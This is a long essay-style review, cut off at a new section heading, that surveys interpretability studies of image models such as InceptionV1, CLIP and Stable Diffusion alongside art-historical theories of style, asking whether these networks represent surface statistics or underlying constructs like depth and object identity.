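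Later neurons use the curve neurons as one would expect, for example to detect circles and spirals. *Curve Circuits* (2021) also reports that neurons with weights set by hand, following the same recipe, respond similarly to the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is unusually thorough evidence for what a feature detects. *Curve Detectors*, another article in the series, describes the neurons as invariant to brightness, texture and colour. But a curve is still part of how an image looks, so the argument for underlying constructs depends more on the object detectors in later layers.

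One circuit recognises dog heads over four layers, with separate pathways for heads facing left and right that inhibit each other. A later neuron takes input from both and responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised by this, because the network could have detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, as a BagNet does. Some of the network's neurons for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. A car neuron in a middle layer also depends on arrangement, responding to windows at the top of its region and wheels at the bottom.

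However, there is less evidence for the dog-head neuron than for curves. It consists mainly of feature visualisation, example images and inspection of the weights. At the time, the researchers still planned to test their account of the circuit by editing those weights. They also found more direct pathways to the later head detectors that bypass the left and right cases. Some neurons can't be described by a single feature. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and in the layer after the car neuron, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

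Olah and colleagues remark that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector would respond to many of the same photographs. The circuit shows which parts the later neuron combines and where they have to be, which makes a pure fur detector an unlikely explanation. But a neuron that responds to correctly arranged dog parts would presumably also respond to a realistic toy dog, so it could be detecting either dogs or dog-shaped things.

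### One neuron for a photograph, a drawing and a name

InceptionV1 also has a neuron that detects people, but it responds to photographs of faces and hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP's neurons generalise much further. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found one that responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". They called such neurons multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person's photograph, sketch and written name. Another CLIP neuron responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

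The researchers also sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. They classed 76% as interpretable, 18% as responding to several things that each made sense, and 6% as uninterpretable. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that pushed its activation above 30 standard deviations were related to him, including caricatures and effigies. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him.

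A printed word and a photograph of a man in a costume share no texture or outline, so a feature that responds to both can't be a surface feature in the sense of texture, colour or brushwork. The network also uses such features. Goh and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that used an average of only three of these neurons per class, and the right label was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of images. That is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few inputs.

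The same breadth makes CLIP easy to fool. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI, where the team worked, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to "$$$". By forcing that neuron to fire, the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words often worked too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper. A person would still see a meerkat, but the word changes CLIP's classification. This makes sense because CLIP was trained to match pictures to their captions, and words in a picture often help with that.

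These errors suggest that the neurons respond to what a picture is about rather than what is in front of the camera. Goh and colleagues compare them to topic features in language models and warn that the phrase "concept neurons" might encourage people to read too much into them. A few neurons seem to group things by spelling, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Not every idea CLIP can recognise has its own neuron. CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but the OpenAI team found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information lies in a direction or some more complicated structure. CLIP therefore offers strong evidence of abstraction, but its abstractions come from captions as well as images.

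### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

Captions rarely mention how far away each part of a scene is, so depth is a cleaner test. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether Stable Diffusion v1, a text-to-image generator trained without depth information, represents the depth of the scenes it generates. In this generator, a denoising network works on a compressed version of the image, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) converts between the compressed version and pixels.

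The researchers generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each. They removed images that were offensive or visibly corrupted, that had no depth to estimate, such as black-and-white comic art, or in which no main object could be found. They trained probes on 246 of the remaining 617 images and tested them on the other 371. Generated scenes have no true depth to measure, so the researchers used two other networks to label the images. MiDaS estimated the relative depth of every pixel, and TRACER marked the salient object, the one that stands out from the background.

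For each layer and step they trained a linear probe. If $\epsilon$ is the layer's activation at one position, the depth probe predicts

$$\hat d = W\epsilon,$$

where $W$ is a single list of learned weights for all positions, and the result is then enlarged to the size of the image. A second linear probe sorts positions into salient object and background. Because the probes apply the same weights everywhere, they can't simply memorise where objects tend to be.

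They scored the object probe with the Dice coefficient. If $A$ is the predicted region and $B$ the labelled one, it is

$$\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For depth they used the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. The best results came from the self-attention layers, which mix information from across the image, while convolutional layers generally gave weaker ones.

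| Source of the activations | Salient object (Dice) | Depth (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| VAE, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The two controls test different alternative explanations. Probes can sometimes find patterns in any large set of numbers, but they did much worse on the network with random weights, so training must have produced most of the signal. The denoising network might also just pass along depth information that a linear probe could already read from the compressed image, but the VAE scores make that unlikely, especially early on.

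Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. The object probe could outline the salient object by the second step. In one example, a hotel room, the depth probe showed the layout at step 5, but MiDaS, a good depth estimator, couldn't recover it from the partly denoised picture until step 11. So at that stage the probe was using information that neither a person nor MiDaS could get from the picture.

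To find out whether the network uses this information, Chen and colleagues changed it. They moved the salient object's mask 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically in an image 512 pixels wide. Then they held the probe fixed and adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the moved mask. They did this in the decoder's self-attention layers for the first five denoising steps, left the prompt and starting noise unchanged, and let the network finish the picture. They made five moves for each of the 371 test images, or 1,855 interventions in total. For depth, they moved the whole depth map in the same way and adjusted the activations in all the self-attention layers for the first three denoising steps.

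The median Dice coefficient between the moved mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures. The unedited figure is well above zero because a large object still overlaps its old position after a short move. For example, a square 300 pixels wide, moved 100 pixels across and 100 down, overlaps its old position by 44%. For depth, the median error fell from 1.02 to 0.63. Chen and colleagues don't report a success rate, so one can't say what share of the edits worked. But the pictures clearly moved towards the targets, and the final depth error was not far above the probe's own average error of 0.53 at step 5.

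### Which properties of a scene a probe can read

MiDaS and TRACER are themselves neural networks, so a probe trained on their output may learn their mistakes. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* by using annotated real photographs. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through Stable Diffusion's denoising network, and averaged the activations over each marked region. They then trained a linear classifier on these averages to answer a yes-or-no question about two regions, such as whether one is farther away or whether one is the shadow of the other. They tested several encoders in the same way, without the noise.

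The scores below are areas under the ROC curve. A score of 96 means the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair 96% of the time. Guessing would give 50.

| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first farther away? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
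| Does the second support the first? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 |
| Are they parts of one object, split by something in front? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 |

Depth, shadows and support are easy to read from the activations, while material and occlusion are harder. Material came last for Stable Diffusion. If the activations mostly described texture, one might expect it to score near the top, because wood and fabric differ in texture more obviously than near and far things do. However, the questions differ in difficulty and the material labels cover 46 categories, so the order is only suggestive. Zhan and colleagues also note that a low score could mean either that the network represents the property badly or that it represents it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

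The best time step also differed. For material it was step 20 out of 1,000, where the photograph has very little noise. It was step 160 for perpendicular planes and step 360 for regions on the same plane. This is consistent with the idea that the network works out the large surfaces while the image is still noisy and needs a clean image to tell materials apart.

### From colour to objects, layer by layer

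Probes test for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, instead trained SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and a classifier trained on labels), then annotated 200 of the resulting features per layer, 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, both the authors and 16 people from outside the field found that, in every layer, SAE features were easier to interpret than single neurons.

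Early layers mostly had features for colours, lines and other local patterns, and later layers had more features for object parts and whole objects. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls within one of the transformer's square patches. A feature at layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some seemed to represent properties of a scene's geometry, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point, which a search for textures and objects could easily miss.

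The transformers also have curve detectors that together cover all angles, as InceptionV1 does. Kim and colleagues traced one of them back through the classifier and found that colour contrasts feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and curve detectors combine into a more complex one. This circuit closely resembles the one in InceptionV1 even though the architectures are very different, which makes it less likely that either circuit is an accident of one network.

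To trace circuits, they estimated how much each feature affects later features and the final answer, and kept the strongest connections. On their own, circuits of different sizes reproduced an average of 94.1% of the classifier's score for a class, 85.1% of DINOv2's and 82.3% of CLIP's, compared with about 30% for features picked at random.

One circuit in the classifier recognises Granny Smith apples. Features for the colour green dominate from layer 0 to layer 5. A detector for round shapes appears at layer 6 and becomes a detector for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature at layer 9 responds only to Granny Smiths. The network therefore moves from surface properties to the object roughly as the constructs view predicts, but the object feature is still built from greenness and roundness, which a green tennis ball would also have.

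A feature deep in the network may combine parts of an object with things that often appear next to it. The feature for "freight car" near the end of the classifier, for example, draws on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti often appears in photographs of freight cars, but it is not part of a freight car.

### Readable but unused

A probe can read a property that the model never uses, as with paintings in the made-up cat-and-dog classifier. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) gives this as a reason to use controls. The same objection applies to the scores from Zhan and colleagues, who trained classifiers on the activations but did not change the activations.

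It is easy to think that an experiment has answered this objection when it hasn't. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a vision transformer trained only to classify images. Depth was readable to within about 88 centimetres on average at the best layers. Sanghavi then removed from every activation $h$ its component along the probe's weight vector $w$:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

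The probe's error rose by 49% to 165%, while removing a random direction made little difference. Sanghavi presents this as causal evidence that the depth signal is concentrated in one direction. But a linear probe's prediction is $w\cdot h + b$ for some constant $b$. After the removal, $w\cdot h'$ is zero, so the probe predicts $b$ for every patch of every image. Its error has to rise whether or not the network uses depth, and whether or not other directions also contain it. Removing a random direction has little effect because, in a space of 768 dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to $w$.

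Sanghavi mentions the worry about circularity and answers that the error rises smoothly as one removes more of the direction. That also follows from the formula, since removing a fraction $\alpha$ gives the prediction $(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot h + b$. A better test would be whether removing the direction changes the classifier's labels. In this network it might not, because depth became harder to read in the last layer and the probes left out the separate token that summarises the image.

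Chen and colleagues' experiment passes this test because they measured the effect on the finished picture. Their edits were large, since gradient descent could change many numbers in several layers, and might have pushed the network into states it never normally reaches. Even so, an edit unrelated to layout would be unlikely to move an object to a spot chosen in advance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Stable Diffusion v1 uses the layout information that can be read from it.

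Kim and colleagues removed the spurious feature, such as graffiti for freight cars, from one classifier in seven classes where earlier work had found that problem. The classifier became better at telling images of the real object from images with only the spurious feature (the average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.854 to 0.904), and its overall accuracy hardly changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. The feature clearly affected the labels, but it represented something that appears with the object. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses a feature without showing that the feature tracks the right thing.

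Work on diffusion models since 2025 has made interventions more common. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the images that most activate a feature as evidence of correlation only. To test for causation, it boosts the SAE features for an object in one quarter of the picture and sets them to zero elsewhere, so that the object should appear only there. It makes similar edits across the whole picture to change its style. Steering can therefore provide evidence for both sides of the dispute. If boosting one feature adds a dog and boosting another turns the picture into a watercolour, the network uses both object features and style features.

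*DifFRACT* (2026) applies interventions to FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which are newer than the model that Chen and colleagues studied. It also uses people for some of the scoring that Chen and colleagues automated. In ten experiments on one version of FLUX.1, annotators compared images made with and without the intervention, without knowing which was which, and chose from a fixed list of answers. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, who agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.71 to 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the other generators, *DifFRACT* repeats only analyses of timing and colour, not depth, and a vision-language model did all the rating. Each case study starts with a search for a feature that fits the phenomenon, so this method can test individual features but can't show how common constructs are among a model's features.

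### Depth or the signs of depth

A flat picture shows depth only through cues such as perspective, overlap, blur and the size of familiar things. A probe that predicts depth might therefore rely on one of these cues. In photographs of rooms, even height in the frame helps predict depth, because the floor at the bottom is usually closer than the wall above it.

Sanghavi's control was a transformer with random weights, which encodes the position of each patch but has learned nothing about rooms. A probe on its activations still predicted depth with an average error of about 1.1 metres, compared with 0.88 for the trained network, so training reduced the error by only about a fifth. This result also casts doubt on Zhan and colleagues' near-perfect depth scores, since their photographs came from the same collection of indoor scenes and position alone may be enough to classify many of the pairs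 correctly. Their lower score of 86.0 for perpendicular planes may be better evidence of geometry, because height in the frame is a poor guide to whether two surfaces meet at a right angle.

Interventions are weaker evidence against this objection than against the first. Chen and colleagues moved a depth map sideways and up or down, which mostly tested whether the network would put the same things in a different part of the frame. A network that represented only the outlines of objects, and not their distance, might pass that test. They also used MiDaS to estimate the depth of the new picture, and MiDaS has to rely on the same pictorial signs.

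Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test of distance itself. They copied an object's depth map to another part of the scene and then increased the copy's depth in steps. A second object appeared and seemed to move away from the viewer. In two examples it also became blurred, although the edited depth map didn't specify blur. In another it shrank, but this is less informative because the researchers had already shrunk the distant object in the map to respect perspective. They had to prepare these edits by hand, so there is no score for the whole test set.

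The blur is the more interesting result because we would expect it if the network computes distance and then uses that to determine how distant things should look. People also infer depth in a photograph from pictorial cues, so a feature isn't superficial just because it depends on them. But it matters whether the feature combines many cues or follows just one. A feature that follows height in the frame would fail on a photograph of a ceiling, while one that combines perspective, overlap and size should still work.

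Experimenters can separate these possibilities by controlling the scene. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) renders artificial scenes for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and can swap the objects' colours without changing their positions, their shapes or the camera movement. Probes on these models explained only about 28% of the variance in the objects' depth, and the paper acknowledges that even this could come from pictorial depth cues. *Beyond the Training Cameras* tests probes for viewing direction on viewpoints outside their training range, where a shortcut that worked on the training views is more likely to fail. Combining controls like these with edits to a generator's activations would directly test whether one internal variable for distance controls several depth cues at once.

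## The case that the distinction is drawn in the wrong place

Researchers who think image models learn surface statistics and those who think they learn underlying constructs both assume that a feature belongs on one side or the other. Some people reject this assumption. They raise two objections, either of which could be right without the other. The first is that viewers have to infer style, the standard example of a surface property, much as they infer species or distance. The second is that many of a model's features may match no human category, so it is a mistake to ask which side they belong on.

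### Style as something inferred

Archaeologists use style as evidence of where and when an undated object, such as a vase, was made. In his 1953 essay *Style*, the art historian Meyer Schapiro wrote that the word usually means the constant form in the art of a person or group, and sometimes also the constant elements, qualities and expression. A viewer has to compare several paintings to work out which properties are constant.

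Schapiro also warned that single elements rarely identify a style. Gothic and Islamic buildings both have pointed arches, and to tell them apart one has to look at how the builders combined the arches with everything else. The Gram matrix ignores position, so it fits this idea of style poorly.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman went further in *The Status of Style* (1975). He denied that style is only a matter of how a work presents its subject. Architecture and most music have no subject, so their style can't be a way of presenting one. And sometimes the subject is part of the style. A historian who explains the past through battles differs in both subject and style from one who explains it through social change. By the same reasoning, Monet's habit of painting ponds could be part of his style, along with his broken brushstrokes.

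For Goodman, a feature of style has to be characteristic of an author, period, place or school, and it has to be part of how the work functions as a symbol (what it depicts, expresses or exemplifies). The second condition excludes a painter's signature, even though it identifies the painter more reliably than brushwork does. A network that sorted paintings by their signatures would therefore get the labels right without representing style, just as a network can recognise a tench by the fingers of the angler holding it. It is odd to treat style as the shortcut when a network can also take shortcuts in recognising style.

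Heinrich Wölfflin, an art historian of the early twentieth century, used five pairs of opposites to distinguish Renaissance from Baroque style. "Linear" pictures have crisp outlines, while "painterly" ones have edges that merge. "Planar" pictures arrange their figures in layers parallel to the canvas, while "recessional" ones lead the eye into the distance. The other pairs are closed and open form, multiplicity and unity, and absolute and relative clarity.

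The planar and recessional pair is hard to reconcile with the view that style is a surface property. It concerns how a picture lays out depth, and Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg looked for depth in Stable Diffusion as an example of something beneath the surface. So an art historian can count as style the same property that an interpretability researcher counts as an underlying construct.

### What networks learn when they learn to name styles

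In *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018) tested whether anything like Wölfflin's pairs appears inside a network. They trained several convolutional networks on about 77,000 digitised paintings with 20 style labels, such as Early Renaissance, Cubism and Pop art. The networks correctly labelled between 45% and 64% of the test paintings. Always answering "Impressionism", the most common label, would be right about 17% of the time.

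The training data included neither dates nor the order in which the styles appeared. After training, the researchers took 1,485 paintings by 60 artists and looked for the directions along which the networks' activations varied most. In one network, the paintings formed a rough circle on the first two directions, running clockwise from the Renaissance through Baroque and Impressionism to abstract and Pop art. A painting's position around the circle had a correlation of 0.69 with its date. Across five networks, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. Networks trained only on paintings did about as well as those first trained on photographs, so the order didn't come from the photographs.

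Art historians also rated 1,000 of the paintings on each of Wölfflin's pairs. In every network, the first direction correlated most with planar versus recessional (0.37 to 0.53, ignoring sign) and the second with linear versus painterly (0.26 to 0.48). These correlations are modest, since the shared variation (the correlation squared) is at most 28% for the first direction and 23% for the second.

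The first direction also separated figurative art from abstract and distorted art, which Elgammal and colleagues offer as an alternative interpretation. That interpretation is partly about subject matter, since a colour field painting shows no people. This is consistent with Goodman's view, in which style can include subject matter. But someone who defines style as what remains without the subject would have to say that the network's main direction for style partly captures subject matter too.

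The results warrant caution. The labels are mostly names of periods or movements, and neighbouring periods tend to look alike, so a network that places similar-looking styles close together will produce something like a historical order without representing time. Art historians also applied the labels after the fact, sometimes centuries later, according to Elgammal and colleagues. Wölfflin's comparisons have become a standard way of teaching art history, so the labels may account for some of the agreement between the networks and Wölfflin.

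The paper also claims that art history intrinsically has a small number of underlying factors. In all the networks with two extra layers, ten or fewer directions held 95% of the variation. But the researchers had added those layers to compress the representation, which cut the number of directions needed from 201 to 9 in one network and from 491 to 6 in another. Sorting paintings into 20 classes also requires at most 19 directions, however complicated art history is.

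Wölfflin's scheme didn't cover everything the networks had learned. In each network, one of the first five directions barely correlated with any of his five pairs. In one analysis, a direction of this kind separated Impressionism from Post-Impressionism. Art historians also don't treat style as a settled standard for checking a machine. Elsner (2003), in *Style*, writes that the history of style dominated the discipline for most of the twentieth century but has been dead since the upheavals of the 1970s and 1980s.

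Still, the networks give some support to the idea that style is a construct. Paintings of a pond, a boulevard and a person can all be labelled "Impressionism", even though most of their pixels differ. To apply that label, a network has to find something the paintings share. It is still unclear how abstract that shared property is.

*Zooming in on style* (Zhao, Stumpel and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to think it may be fairly shallow. The researchers cut apples out of 48 mostly Western European paintings from the fifteenth to the twenty-first century, which removed the composition and nearly all the subject. 415 people judged which apples looked alike in style. The researchers turned these judgements into a three-dimensional map, and the year of the painting correlated strongly with position on the map. As with the networks, part of the correlation was with the angle around a circle.

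So a painted apple is enough to recover some of the history of Western art. Zhao and colleagues concluded that texture and colour matter to how people perceive style, and that people can sometimes see style in very small fragments. Elgammal's networks could therefore have got much of their chronology from the handling of paint, without representing composition or depth. This makes a historical order in a network's activations weak evidence that the network represents the richer kind of style that Schapiro and Goodman had in mind, though it doesn't show that style is the same thing as texture.

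### How people see style

In *The psychophysics of style*, Boger and Firestone (2024) compare seeing style to reading a letter in an unfamiliar typeface and to colour constancy, which is the ability to see that a sheet of paper is white even under a yellow lamp. The light reaching the eye depends on both the lamp and the paper, so neither can be read directly from the image, and the visual system has to separate their contributions. If the comparison holds, style and content are both causes that people infer from the same pixels, and style is not just a surface property that they register automatically.

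Boger and Firestone found three effects in nine experiments. In the first few experiments, people saw arrays of scenes rendered in the styles of famous artists and had to count the scenes of one type, such as mountains. They were faster and more accurate when all the pictures had the same style. The effect built up over time and remained after controls for colour and luminance.

In the next experiments, people saw two pictures and judged whether anything had changed. They noticed a change of content (a Monet pond becoming a Monet building) more easily than a change of style (a Monet pond becoming a Klimt pond). This was true even when the images' low-level statistics predicted the opposite. People seem to look past style in something like the way they look past the colour of lamplight.

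The last group of experiments used cutlery. After seeing a fork and knife from one set, people falsely remembered seeing the matching spoon, and the effect persisted after controlling for low-level similarity. A record of how the fork and knife looked wouldn't include a spoon, so people must have picked up something that let them infer how a spoon in the same set would look. A feature that supports predictions about unseen objects functions as an underlying construct.

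The cutlery result is probably the best evidence that style isn't just surface, because the counting and detection experiments used pictures made with style-transfer networks. Those pictures vary in style as a computer scientist would define it, and the results might not hold for Goodman's broader notion. The detection result also gives some support for separating style from content, since human vision apparently treats them differently.

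*What does the brain tell us about abstract art?* describes a study of brain responses in which the processing of style started later and developed more slowly than the processing of content. This would fit the idea that style is an abstract property built up at a late stage rather than a sum of low-level ones. But the same article reports a simpler possible explanation for the delay, which is that people have had far more practice with content because they name objects all day and rarely classify artistic styles.

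Networks trained to recognise objects also contain information about style. *How do we see style?* (Brielmann, 2025), a commentary on the experiments, reports that people's judgements of how similar two painterly styles are closely match the similarity of the images' encodings in such a network. This shows only that the information is available, since nobody tested the effect of changing the encodings.

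### Features without names

The argument so far has been that people put named features on the wrong side of the line between surface style and underlying constructs. A more radical doubt is whether many of the features have names at all.

Joseph (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, explains why images are harder to describe than text. Each piece of a language model's input comes from a fixed vocabulary, but images have no such vocabulary. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and there is no way to tell which from the patch alone. "Yellow" describes how the patch looks and "animal" describes what it belongs to, so the choice of word can determine whether the feature seems to capture surface or construct.

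Joseph's demonstration shows the problem with relying on a fixed list of labels. She passed the activations for each patch of an image through the model's classification layer, which has 1,000 ImageNet labels. This worked surprisingly well for a picture of a cat in a toilet, where the cat's patches were labelled "cat" and the others "toilet". But the centre of a green apple was labelled "bagel", and children playing with a lion were labelled "abaya", a kind of robe. The classifier can only output labels from its list, however badly they fit.

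One reader of Joseph's post asked what an "interpretable image feature" even is. The reader coined the word "frobnoloid" for a type of thing that has no standard name but that a model picks out because doing so is useful. Researchers choose to study concepts they already have words for, and when they call a feature interpretable, they often mean that it matches one of those concepts. A model might do well precisely because it has found a better way to divide up the world, and researchers would then wrongly dismiss its most useful features as noise or as failures of their methods.

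The commenter expects patterns that people have no words for to be more common in images than in text. Painters, photographers and lighting experts have names for some visual patterns, but these vocabularies are scattered and probably cover little of what an image generator can do. The evidence is mostly the commenter's own experience of looking at generated images and repeatedly noticing that the model can do something the commenter can't put into words. The commenter concedes that someone who knew more about art or optics might find the words.

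Joseph agreed, adding that English is one way to divide up perception and that other ways might be just as coherent. People who look closely at something often need new words, as wine tasters and make-up artists do. She also suggested that a model trained on images alone, such as DINO, may be less tied to human categories than CLIP, which would also make it harder for people to understand. She described these as intuitions she hadn't yet made precise.

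Her examples of new words also weaken the argument, though. Before make-up artists had a word for contouring, the effect was still a real pattern of light and shade with a describable cause. So a feature without a name may still follow a surface pattern or an underlying cause. (How many features people can in fact name is something researchers have started to measure.)

The distinction has more trouble with artefacts, which are patterns that come from the interaction between the data and the system that processes it. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Cameron Buckner proposes that some of the strange patterns networks use may be artefacts. Lens flare is an example from photography. Sunlight passing through the lens produces bright streaks that are neither marks on an object in the scene nor defects in the lens. A naive viewer might mistake them for something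 in the sky, but someone who understands them can use them to work out where the sun is.

The corner detector that Kim and colleagues found in a vision transformer might be a small example of this, since it works only for corners within a single patch. The patch boundaries don't correspond to anything in the scene, and shifting the picture by a few pixels could change the response. The feature still carries information about corners, but anyone using it would need to know about the patches.

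Buckner's title refers to a puzzle that Goodman posed two decades before he wrote about style. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, so past observations fit both words equally well. Goodman thought we trust "green" partly because people have used it successfully in many earlier predictions. Unnamed features have no such record, which is a reason to test them before relying on them but not a reason to conclude that they are superficial.

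### Whether a list of features is enough

A researcher could still find and study a feature that has no name. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, questions whether a list of features could ever describe a model completely. It separates the weak claim that networks represent some or many of their features as directions from the strong claim that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. The essay accepts that a lot of evidence supports the weak claim, but argues that finding many such directions does little to support the strong one.

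One worry is that a larger dictionary of features isn't always better, because it might list combinations instead of their parts. If a network represents colour and shape separately, with three values for each, six directions describe it. A larger dictionary might contain nine, one for each coloured shape, just as a sparse autoencoder might learn "painted cat" instead of "cat" and "painting". With 20 styles and 1,000 kinds of object, there would be 20,000 combined directions instead of 1,020 separate ones. It would make no sense to ask whether an entry such as "Cubist guitar" captures style or content, because it combines both.

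The features a model uses might also not fit into one list of this kind. Lucius Bushnaq argues on an online forum that they don't need to form a dictionary for the model's activations. Suppose that later layers of the cat-and-dog classifier from the beginning use the cat number, the painting number and the diagonal for "painted cat". The Van Gogh cat's activation is (1, 1), which equals the sum of cat and painting, and also equals the diagonal alone. Adding all three would give (2, 2). A sparse autoencoder has to rebuild the activation by addition, so it can't give all three their full strength, although the model uses all three.

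A feature also does not have to be a single direction. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, break activations into spaces of several dimensions and report that most concepts in the models they studied need more than one dimension. Their introductory example is a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood and have green or red leaves. If one space contained all of those variations, it would represent both the object category and its changing appearance, and the question of surface or construct would apply to directions within the feature rather than to the feature as a whole.

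The essay's most far-reaching doubt comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge that is not explicitly represented anywhere inside it. A chess program might always move its knights legally without containing a variable for the rule. Similarly, an image generator might draw consistent shadows without a variable for the direction of the light, perhaps through many small adjustments between neighbouring parts of the image. A researcher looking through its features would find no light source and might wrongly conclude that the generator had learned only the look of shadows.

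The essay presents these only as possibilities. Its examples mostly concern language models, and it doesn't estimate how much of any network works this way. Researchers have found many directions in image models that affect the output, and people can still ask what those directions track. The essay's arguments count against conclusions about a whole model, especially the conclusion that it lacks some construct because nobody has found a feature for it.

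### Changing the image to settle the question

People who want to keep the distinction have a good reply to both objections. They can change how an image looks without changing what it shows, and see whether the feature's value stays the same. If a model works on photographs but fails on drawings, that matters to anyone who wants to use it on drawings. The test doesn't depend on what philosophers call style or on whether anyone has a name for the feature, and it can be applied to frobnoloids too. A feature that responds to the same part of a scene in a photograph, an etching and a watercolour is responding to something other than the medium, even if we don't yet know what.

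Write $f(x)$ for the feature's value on an image $x$, and $T$ for the set of changes that it should ignore. The feature passes if

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in T.$$

In practice, approximate equality is enough. But a feature that never changes would meet this condition for any $T$, so the test also needs a second set of changes, $S$, to which the feature has to respond. For a "zebra" feature, $T$ might include repainting the picture, and $S$ might include replacing the zebra with a horse.

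The table shows how four made-up features would behave under four changes to a photograph of a standing zebra.

| What the feature follows | Redraw it in watercolour | Make the zebra lie down | Dye the zebra grey | Replace it with a horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Outline | Same | Changes | Same | Barely changes |
| Species | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
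| Medium | Changes | Same | Same | Same |

If watercolours are the only test, stripes, outline and species all look like underlying constructs. Only the dyed zebra in the table separates a stripe detector from a species detector. The medium, a clear case of style, stays the same under every change except the first. If we swap the two sets, so that the feature has to ignore horses and respond to watercolour, the same formula tests for style instead of content.

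Given this reply, the distinction holds, but only relative to a stated change of appearance. The test can't determine which changes leave the important thing alone, so somebody has to decide that beforehand. Formal work on the subject makes this choice explicit by defining content as whatever a chosen set of changes leaves fixed. Brielmann defines style as those aspects of an object's appearance that can vary without changing its identity, and then asks whether a spork is a stylised fork or an object of its own. The spork's short prongs are a matter of style if the identity in question is "cutlery", but may not be if it is "fork".

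Researchers already draw the line in different places. *Who drew this?* (Liu, Firestone and Boger, 2025), a study of how children see style, gives typeface, material and pose as examples of form rather than content. But Zhan and colleagues probed Stable Diffusion for material as a physical property of scenes. Practical uses can also depend on these features, since a robot has to detect what a cup is made of to pick it up, and a yoga app has to detect the pose.

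It can also be hard to change form without changing content. *Combining universal beauty and cultural context in a unifying model* points out that the two aren't independent, because an apple has a smooth, shiny surface and a hedgehog has spikes. Smoothing the hedgehog would change its texture, but it would also make it look much less like a hedgehog. A feature that responded to this edit might be tracking either the texture or the animal.

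Facts about the world partly determine which changes should leave a construct the same. Turning on a lamp doesn't change a zebra's species, however we define content. But a painter's training also stays the same when he switches from painting ponds to painting buildings, so the same argument supports treating style as a construct.

In other cases, the right set depends on what the model is for. A feature like CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, which responds to both pictures and words, is useful for searching a collection for anything to do with Spider-Man. But responding to words can cause errors when the task is to identify the animal in a photograph, as with the meerkat labelled "iPod".

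## Do image classifiers go by shape or by texture?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment that tests classifiers with altered images. Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always went by the shape, while classifiers trained on ImageNet mostly went by the texture.

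### A cat with the skin of an elephant

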